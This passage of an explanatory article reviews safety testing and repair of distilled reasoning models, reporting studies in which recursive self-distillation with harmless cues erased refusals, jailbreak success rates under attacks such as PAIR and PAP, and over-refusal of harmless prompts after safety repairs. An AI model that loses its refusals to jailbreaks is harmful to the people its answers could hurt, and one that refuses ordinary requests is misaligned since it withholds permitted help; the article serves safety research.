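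The release posts report results on capability benchmarks but not on safety. Safety testers could start with the 14B version of Cogito v1, whose parent is the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, according to Deep Cogito's model card. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from the same checkpoint, and Alibaba made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from it. Testers could therefore compare three ways of turning one pretrained model into an assistant, but this wouldn't isolate the effect of IDA because the developers also used different data.

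Cogito models can answer directly or reason first, and both modes need testing. If distillation has trained the models to give the results of reasoning directly, an undesirable behavior that began in the reasoning could also appear in the direct answers, with no reasoning trace to show where it came from.

### On-policy and off-policy distillation

R1's students learned by *off-policy* distillation, which means training on text the student didn't write, usually the teacher's. In *on-policy* distillation, the student trains on its own responses, including its mistakes, with the teacher's probabilities as a guide.

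In *self-distillation*, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees some extra text $f$, such as a hint or feedback, and the student learns to respond as if it had seen that text. When each updated student becomes the next teacher, the process is called *recursive self-distillation*. Developers also use self-distillation to restore safety.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested both forms. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\bar\pi$ for the same model held fixed during an update. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the losses are

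$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The off-policy loss uses responses that the model writes after seeing $f$. It penalises the student for giving low probability to words that have high probability under the teacher. The on-policy loss uses responses that the model writes without $f$, and it penalises the student for giving high probability to words that have low probability under the teacher.

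The extra text comes before the response in off-policy distillation, like part of the request, and after it in on-policy distillation, like a user's reaction. The on-policy teacher then reassesses the response in light of that text.

### Harmless cues that made models unsafe

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, on 20 harmful prompts. The prompts covered weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, and two were jailbreaks. The extra text was a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Each update used one prompt and one new response, and the updated model served as both teacher and student for the next update.

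The team describes all the initial responses as safe. Qwen3's were the most clearly safe, since it refused 19 of the 20 prompts outright and responded to the other with warnings. Phi-4 often changed the subject, for example by answering a question about stealing with advice on preventing theft. When asked for a weapon made from household materials, it declined but then listed objects that could be used for self-defence, so a strict judge might not call every response safe.

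The team measured compliance on 440 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench that were not among the training prompts. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. With the owl cue, Phi-4's compliance reached 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% after "Excellent", though Qwen3 reached 73% with the owl cue.

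These figures come from the worst usable point in training. The team discarded versions that gave broken output, such as one word repeated endlessly, more than 5% of the time. From the rest, it chose the version with the highest combined score for unsafe behaviour on a separate set of questions. The 97% therefore shows how far safety can fall, and a developer who stops training at an arbitrary point should not expect the same result.

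However, the worst point came early. With "Excellent", those off-policy versions had received only 120 updates for Qwen3 and 80 for Phi-4, compared with 315 for s1.1.

### Which parts of the procedure do the damage

Several controls help to narrow down the cause:

- **A cue to refuse.** With "Do not help with my request" as the cue, unsafe behaviour fell or stayed about the same. The team picked the worst usable version here as well, so the result isn't due to a kinder choice of checkpoint.
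- **No recursion.** Ordinary fine-tuning on the first teacher's safe answers slightly lowered compliance. Off-policy self-distillation with a teacher that never changed didn't raise it either.
- **General ability.** The unsafe models did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have noticed nothing.

The second control is the most informative, because it points to the constant replacement of the teacher. An invented example shows why that could matter. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a compliant word 1% of the time, and a cue raises this to 5%. A student that learns from a fixed teacher stops at 5%. If each student instead becomes the next teacher, and the cue multiplies the odds by the same factor each round, the rate rises from 5% to 22%, then 59%, then 88%.

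Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar process. Their models moved furthest from their original probabilities in the first few tokens of a reply, which fits the shallow-refusal explanation. But this better explains why the effect grew than why it moved towards compliance, since neither harmless cue increased compliance at the start, when the team only added it to the prompts. Perhaps the cues first made the usual refusal opening less likely, and compliance increased only later.

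The team also varied the training prompts, keeping "Excellent" as the cue. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
| Harmless, selected as most risky | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |
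| Harmless, selected as least risky | 28% | 23% | 55% | 47% |

The paper reports that random harmless prompts alone did no damage in a preliminary trial, but it gives no figures. Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones didn't reliably protect against damage. The paper reports that mixtures did less damage than harmful prompts alone, but Phi-4 reached 99% compliance after off-policy training on 15 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones, compared with 94% with harmful prompts only.

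To select risky harmless prompts, the researchers took pairs of answers to harmful questions, one from an already unsafe model and one from the original. They defined $J$ as the average difference in log-probability per token between the unsafe answer and the safe one. For each harmless prompt $i$, they calculated the parameters $\theta'_i$ that one training update would produce and scored the prompt by

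$$s_i = \nabla J(\theta)\cdot(\theta'_i - \theta)$$

A high score predicts that training on the prompt will make unsafe answers relatively more likely. The team trained on the highest-scoring prompts and repeated the selection as the model changed. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident, so the 83% shows only that harmless data can have this effect.

The results for the lowest-scoring prompts are more worrying. These prompts were meant to be the safest available, yet Phi-4's compliance still roughly doubled. Either the score is a poor filter for that model, or ordinary harmless prompts are less safe than the preliminary trial suggested. A full run with randomly chosen harmless prompts would help settle this.

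Compliance rates also overstate the severity of some results. After off-policy training on the risky harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of the SORRY-Bench questions but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT, where the judge rated how harmful each answer was. Many of the new answers may not have been very useful.

Another experiment replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user instructed to accept refusals. In the off-policy version, the user stated a preference before each response, such as for clear explanations, and Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64%. In the on-policy version, the user reacted to each response, and compliance rose to as much as 55%. However, the on-policy user had to praise whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they appeared.

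Larger models changed more. Across six Qwen3 sizes, the smallest model became slightly safer, while the 32B model's compliance rose by 64 percentage points. The small models were more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse.

These figures can't be applied directly to Cogito, because a cue such as "Excellent" doesn't help a model solve anything and so isn't amplification in Christiano's sense. The printed training answers are also short replies without reasoning traces. The experiment does show that repeated self-training can destroy refusal even when every initial example looks safe. A test that replaced the cue with extra reasoning time, and the prompts with mathematics problems, would be much closer to what Deep Cogito describes.

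### What to measure after each round

The most useful addition to an ordinary safety test is to run it on the amplified system as well as on the model before and after the round. The attack success rates in this table are invented:

| | Model before | Amplified system | Model after | Likely source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4% | 5% | 15% | Distillation |
| Case B | 4% | 14% | 15% | Amplification |

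In case A, the developer should look at the training data and the loss. In case B, the new model has accurately copied a system that was already less safe, so the developer should look at how that system generates and selects answers. If the extra text is a cue or feedback, the amplified system is the model with that text in its prompt.

The tester should use the same harmful prompts, harmless prompts and settings in every round. They should also measure over-refusal, because a cue could also push a model towards refusing everything. They should report the share of broken responses in a separate column, since a model that only repeats itself may otherwise count as safe.

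The tester can measure how far the first ten or so tokens of the model's responses to harmful prompts have drifted from the original model's. This takes little compute and can reveal a problem before the refusal rate changes.

Armstrong's objection implies that the model needs new tests as it improves. A version that has learned to operate a web browser should be tested on harmful tasks that involve browsing, even if its refusals in conversation haven't changed. The original model should be given the same tasks, though it may fail some because it can't do them.

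The amount of training in a "round" can also vary widely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the teacher after every update, whereas another developer might make thousands of updates before replacing it. Testing only at the end of a long round could miss the point at which safety fell. A small test every 20 to 50 updates, with a full one at the end of each round, would have caught the changes in Qwen3 and Phi-4.

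### When to stop

The developer should set a limit on the total loss before training starts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful prompts, where the limit is a rise of 5 points in the attack success rate:

| Version | Attack success rate | Rise since previous version | Rise since original | 95% interval for rise since original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Round 1 | 3.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | −0.2 to 1.8 |
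| Round 2 | 5.2% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Round 3 | 7.0% | 1.8 points | 4.0 points | 2.6 to 5.4 |

The paired intervals are based on assumed counts: compared with the original model, 18, 32 and 48 prompts became unsafe after rounds 1, 2 and 3, while 10, 10 and 8 became safe. After round 3, the interval includes rises of more than 5 points for the first time, so the developer should stop and go back to round 2. A rule that allowed a rise of up to 2 points per round would have passed all three rounds, and could have kept passing new ones indefinitely.

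Stopping when the interval reaches the limit, rather than when the measured rise does, also discourages small tests. With fewer prompts the interval is wider, so the developer has to stop sooner.

Before release, the chosen version needs one more test on harmful prompts that played no part in earlier decisions. If a developer compares twenty checkpoints on the same prompts and keeps the one that looks safest, its score will be partly luck. Testing it on new prompts shows how much of the apparent safety remains.

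## Restoring safety and checking the repair

A developer whose student model has become unsafe can distil it again with better data or repair the finished model. Most methods for doing either use *safety traces*, training examples that contain reasoning about whether a request is harmful, followed by a refusal or an answer as appropriate. The methods differ mainly in where the traces come from and when the student trains on them.

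### Adding safety traces during distillation

The option that needs the fewest resources is to include some safety traces in the distillation data from the start. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B, starting from its parent, on the usual 1,000 examples plus 50 from STAR-1. They did the same with a Llama model trained on the s1 data. STAR-1 is a public set of 1,000 safety traces based on AI companies' usage policies. In a typical trace, the model names the policy that a request would break, explains why, and refuses.

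| Attack success rate | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety traces | Llama 8B on s1 data | With 50 safety traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive jailbreak | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Request reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

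The retrained s1.1-7B is about as safe as its parent on plain requests, and its mathematics and science scores didn't fall. Jailbreaks still succeed against it about three times as often as plain requests. Adding more traces of the same kind barely helps, since the full STAR-1 set only lowered the Llama model's WildJailbreak rate to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data should include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

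The study didn't test whether the retrained models refuse harmless requests. This gap is important because STAR-1 caused a lot of over-refusal in another study.

### Training the finished student on safety traces

Someone who downloads a student model can't change how it was distilled, but can train it further. Besides STAR-1, two sets of safety training data are often mentioned. RealSafe-R1 used 15,000 traces that R1 generated when prompted to look out for risks. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, though two later papers disagree about whether R1 or its 70B student generated them.

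In the largest effort to restore safety to R1's distilled models, Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom trained all six models released in January on about 50,000 examples. Some examples covered topics such as discrimination, and others were ordinary reasoning traces meant to preserve reasoning ability. The table shows averages on the team's Chinese safety tests.

| | Before repair | After repair |
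|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Risky questions refused | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful responses | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The 70B student improved most on harmful responses, which fell by 2.6 points, from 16 to 4 among the 463 questions. Its parent gave 32. The loss in reasoning was modest. Across the repaired models, which also included R1, mathematics scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, and code scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

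The paper's text reports that refusals rose by 18.39 points across all seven models, but its table shows a rise of 8.39, from 60.54% to 68.93%. The team also wrote its training data for the same kinds of risk that the benchmark measures, so the gains may be smaller on other topics. It reports no test of harmless requests, so some of the gains may come from refusing too much.

### Which traces work

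Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of safety trace on the same students. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected responses, and used a classifier to remove unsafe ones. They then trained each student on 1,000 of the remaining examples plus 100 harmless requests.

The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The attack success rate is an average over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, and the reasoning score is an average over two mathematics tests and one code test.

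| Safety traces | Average length (tokens) | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated student) | – | 63.3% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| R1, no special instructions | 566 | 38.0% | 2.7% | 58.8% |
| R1, told to look for risks | 435 | 14.7% | 5.3% | 58.6% |
| R1, also told to refuse without looking for alternatives | 397 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 155 | 7.3% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
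| GPT-4o, checklist of eight kinds of harm | 176 | 4.0% | 10.7% | 57.4% |
| Empty trace and a fixed refusal | 17 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 58.4% |

R1's ordinary safe responses made poor training data even after passing the filter, mainly because of a pattern the team calls *weak vacillation*. In this pattern, R1 decides not to explain how to build a bomb, for example, but considers staying in the character the jailbreak assigned it. The filter keeps such responses because they are harmless in themselves. The share of examples with this pattern rose from 33% before filtering to 66% after.

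In a smaller experiment with 250 examples, removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation left the attack success rate at about 45%. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered it to 21%. Only 6.6% of the original responses had none of these patterns, so changing R1's instructions was more efficient than filtering its responses more strictly.

The traces can be short but not empty. Training on a fixed refusal after an empty trace did not improve the 7B student's safety, and it lowered the 32B student's score on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 52.2%. The 32B student may have learned from the empty traces to skip reasoning in general.

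The 100 harmless requests also mattered. Without them, attack success fell to 2% or less, but over-refusal rose to as much as 54.7%.

With the most carefully instructed R1 traces, average reasoning scores hardly changed in the 7B and 32B students but fell from 47.2% to 41.9% in the 8B Llama student. The 8B student's results need checking because the team measured only 63.8% on MATH-500 before the repair, while other researchers have measured 87% to 90%.

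### The safety tax

In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that safety training restored refusals in reasoning models but made them worse at reasoning, a loss they named the *safety tax*. One of their methods, DirectRefusal, trains the model on refusals that follow a short, fixed reasoning trace.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repeated DirectRefusal on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 1,000 examples. The model's average reasoning score fell from 67.7% to 62.9%, and its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 50%.

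Lee and colleagues argue that the tax comes partly from training on text that the student wouldn't have written. Let $p$ be the student's distribution of responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that pass a safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of just the ones that pass. For any other distribution $r$ of safe responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

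The first term is unavoidable when the training text contains only safe responses. If 40% of the student's responses are safe, it is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. The second term is zero if the training text is a fair sample of the student's own safe responses, and positive if it comes from a teacher that writes differently. The student's own safe responses are therefore the safe training text closest to its existing behaviour. The equation describes only the training text, so it doesn't prove that the trained student will reason better.

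The experimental evidence is mixed. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by the 1.5B R1 student, Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The R1 student is weaker at reasoning, so Qwen3 may have learned to reason less well from it. But the R1 student also lost reasoning ability when it trained on Qwen3's data, which a weaker teacher can't explain.

Other results show that training on unfamiliar text doesn't always damage reasoning. Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each dataset was to Qwen3-1.7B using *perplexity*, which is 1 for perfectly predictable text and rises as the text becomes more surprising. STAR-1 scored 7.35 and the model's own safety data 1.55. Yet the model's reasoning score was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also found that training on GPT-4o's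 brief traces didn't harm the 7B student's reasoning.

Both harmless cases used only about 1,000 examples. That may be too little unfamiliar text to do much damage, whatever its source. The source may matter more when developers train on tens of thousands of examples.

### Letting the student write its own safety traces

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, has four steps:

1. Take the prompts from SafeChain, some harmful and some harmless.
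2. Add an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that it is harmful and that the model should refuse. Leave the harmless prompts unchanged.
3. Have the student respond, and use Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, to remove unsafe responses.
4. Train the student on what remains, without the added instruction.

The instruction is essential. In a version without it, the team sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the training data mostly covered requests the student already refused. Training on this data made Qwen3-8B slightly less safe, whereas ThinkSafe made it much safer.

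Most of R1's students had parents with no refusal training, so it was unclear whether they could write good refusals. With the instruction, the share of responses to harmful prompts that passed the filter was 87% for the 1.5B student, about 97% for the 7B student and more than 99% for the 8B student.

Training on these responses reduced harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 57.0% to 40.2% for the 7B student and from 52.3% to 27.1% for the 8B student. The average reasoning score changed by less than half a point for both students. Removing the reasoning from the refusals made the repair much less effective, in line with the empty-trace result above.

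*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPSA, a method that uses on-policy self-distillation. The student learns from new responses that it writes throughout training, whereas in ThinkSafe it imitates a fixed set of responses. The teacher is a copy of the student with a private instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. This copy stays frozen, unlike the teacher in recursive self-distillation.

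The team tested 30 candidate instructions for harmful requests before any training and picked the one that turned the largest number of unsafe responses into safe ones. Other developers could run the same check with few resources.

Fu, Yu and colleagues compared the methods on three Qwen3 models and two R1 students. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

| Method | Harmful answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Reasoning and code |
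|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 54.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain, written by another model | 41.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe, written once by the student | 17.2% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| OPSA, written by the student during training | 12.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 4.5 points, ThinkSafe by 3.5 and OPSA by 0.4. Fu, Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the safety tax comes from imitating fixed responses, even when the student wrote them. They found that the frozen copy and the student differ most in the first ten tokens of a response, which often determine whether the model refuses. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so most of the training goes to tokens that have little to do with refusal.

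This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing responses during training, because OPSA also uses a better instruction and trains on token probabilities. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the probabilities matter. When they added training on token probabilities for harmless prompts to ThinkSafe, keeping the responses fixed, Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score rose from 44.0% to 45.5% and its safety improved too. A fairer control would use OPSA's instructions and loss on fixed responses.

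### Constraining the update

Another approach limits how far distillation can move the model away from refusal. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for movement along their safety direction. In simplified form, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\big((h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{parent}})\cdot s_\ell\big)^2$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $s_\ell$ is the safety direction there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The student can still change freely in every other direction.

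The method needs only the paired answers used to find the direction, not safety traces. The team trained on 10,000 reasoning examples and first applied the penalty in the layers where training had changed the model's response to harmful prompts much more than to harmless ones. These were layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model and 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model. The movement sometimes reappeared in other layers, so the team had to extend the penalty to them.

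The penalty also made the 7B model write far fewer reasoning traces, so a developer should check that the student still reasons before concluding that the penalty improved the model without a drawback. The method also assumes that the parent refuses harmful requests, so it suits s1.1 better than most of R1's students.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward safe responses directly. Lee and colleagues compared this approach, using R1's algorithm, GRPO, with other methods on Qwen3-0.6B. Their safety average combines harmful answers with refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better.

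| Method | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with token probabilities | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

GRPO preserved reasoning but improved safety the least and took about seven times as long as ThinkSafe. Two of the methods are so close on safety that a second training run could reverse their order.

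Other results are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach compared their Llama model with models repaired by other teams' methods. The best was RECAP, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to recover from flawed reasoning. Its attack success rate was 0.3% on StrongREJECT and 11.3% on WildJailbreak, against 8.1% and 24.6% for their model with 50 safety traces. They don't compare over-refusal or training cost, so RECAP may do worse on either.

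### How a repair can look better than it is

**Combined scores.** A single safety score can make a useless model look good. Lee and colleagues average three rates of harmful answers with one rate of over-refusal, so lower scores are better. A model that refused everything would score 25%, beating the 7B student's 29.5% after ThinkSafe. Harmfulness and over-refusal should therefore be reported separately.

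In tests by Fu, Yu and colleagues, the 1.5B R1 student refused only 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts after ThinkSafe, but 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. A tester who used only XSTest would have concluded that the repair caused no over-refusal.

Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training responses and to score the repaired students. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the student can learn to give such answers without lowering its score. A second classifier and a hand-labelled sample would help catch them.

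Fu, Yu and colleagues tried many human-written jailbreaks on the 8B R1 student, using 159 harmful requests. OPSA reduced the jailbreaks' average success rate from 57.0% to 20.9%. But at least one jailbreak still worked for 98.7% of the requests, down from 100%, so OPSA barely hinders an attacker who can try them all.

**Weakly trained competitors.** In Lee and colleagues' tests, STAR-1 reduced the 7B student's harmful answers on HarmBench only from 57.0% to 53.0%, and the repaired student refused 2.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the STAR-1 team's own version of the same student, which gave no harmful answers to plain requests but refused 34% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, which may have limited STAR-1's effect. Testers should use the developers' released version of a method, if there is one.

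### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In most repair data, the harmful request is explicit. A model trained on this data may learn to refuse such requests but not those whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines information from a long document.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference in 15 models with 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the text contained the whole request. In three others, it contained only incomplete parts, and the model had to work out how they fitted together. The final question was neutral in all four.

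| Average share of safe responses | No added text | About 64,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request stated | 100% | 95% |
| Harmful aim inferred, easiest version | 60% | 45% |
| Harmful aim inferred, hardest version | 52% | 40% |

The models could accurately reconstruct harmless aims from the same kind of fragments, so they generally understood the request. Longer reasoning led to more refusals but didn't close the gap. The scoring was lenient because a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum harmfulness score of 5.

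Even GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, was 99% safe when requests were stated but only 40% to 53% safe when it had to infer them in the longest contexts. This is a reason to be cautious about repairs that use similar safety reasoning, although none of the 15 models was distilled from R1.

A test of a repaired student needs both harmful and harmless aims, each stated outright in one version and left to be inferred in another. The harmless aims show whether the student can infer an aim at all, since a student that can't follow a long document will look safe because it misses the harmful aim. They also show whether the repair has made the student refuse ordinary questions about long documents.

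### One student before and after repair

Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested three repaired versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B alongside the original. PAP rewrites each harmful question to make it more persuasive, and PAIR keeps revising the question in response to the student's answers. Each row of unsafe answers covers the same 50 questions.

| | Untreated | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | R1 told to refuse without alternatives |
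|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | – | 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe, plain questions | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Unsafe, PAP | 32 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Unsafe, PAIR | 33 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 0.8% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 49.2% | 50.8% | 46.7% | 51.7% |
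| LiveCodeBench | 33.1% | 35.5% | 36.2% | 34.9% |

All three repairs appear to work very well on plain questions. They differ under PAIR, which still breaks 21 of the STAR-1 version's 50 refusals. The difference between 4 and 6 unsafe answers in the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

The last version's clearest advantage is its low over-refusal. But its training data included 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and the team tested it on the other 150, so the student had already trained on prompts in the same style. The untreated student's 0.8% also matches 2 refusals out of all 250 harmless XSTest prompts but no whole number out of 150, so the columns may not cover the same prompts. Before choosing this version, a developer should test all four on harmless requests from another source.

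None of the repairs clearly harms reasoning. The largest drop on MATH-500 is 2.8 points, or 14 of 500 problems, with an unpaired 95% interval from a 6.2-point drop to a 0.6-point gain.

### The order in which to rerun the tests

A full comparison after a repair covers the original parent, the unrepaired student and the repaired one. The unrepaired student shows what the repair changed, and the parent shows whether it restored what distillation removed. If the parent had no safety training, the instruct sibling is a more useful target. Starting with the quick tests that are most likely to rule out a repair saves time:

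1. **Reasoning and format.** Run the mathematics and code tests, and count how many responses contain a trace and reach an answer. A student that has stopped reasoning may pass the safety tests for that reason alone.
2. **Plain harmful and harmless requests.** Use new prompts from at least two sources, and a judge that played no part in the training.
3. **Jailbreaks and prompt injection.** Include kinds of attack that weren't in the repair data. Report both the average success rate and the share of requests that at least one attempt broke.
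4. **Traces.** Judge them separately from the answers, since a student may learn to refuse only after writing out the harmful details.
5. **Privacy, unanswerable questions and instruction following.** The repair studies above concentrate on harmful requests, over-refusal and reasoning, so they give little idea of what happens here. A student that refuses more might leak less personal data, or it might discuss the data at greater length in its trace.
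6. **Inferred aims in long contexts.** These tests take the most computation, so they can wait until a version has passed the others.

If the developer changes the repair after a failed test, they have to rerun the tests from the first one, because fixing one problem can worsen another. For instance, adding harmless examples to reduce over-refusal can make jailbreaks more successful.
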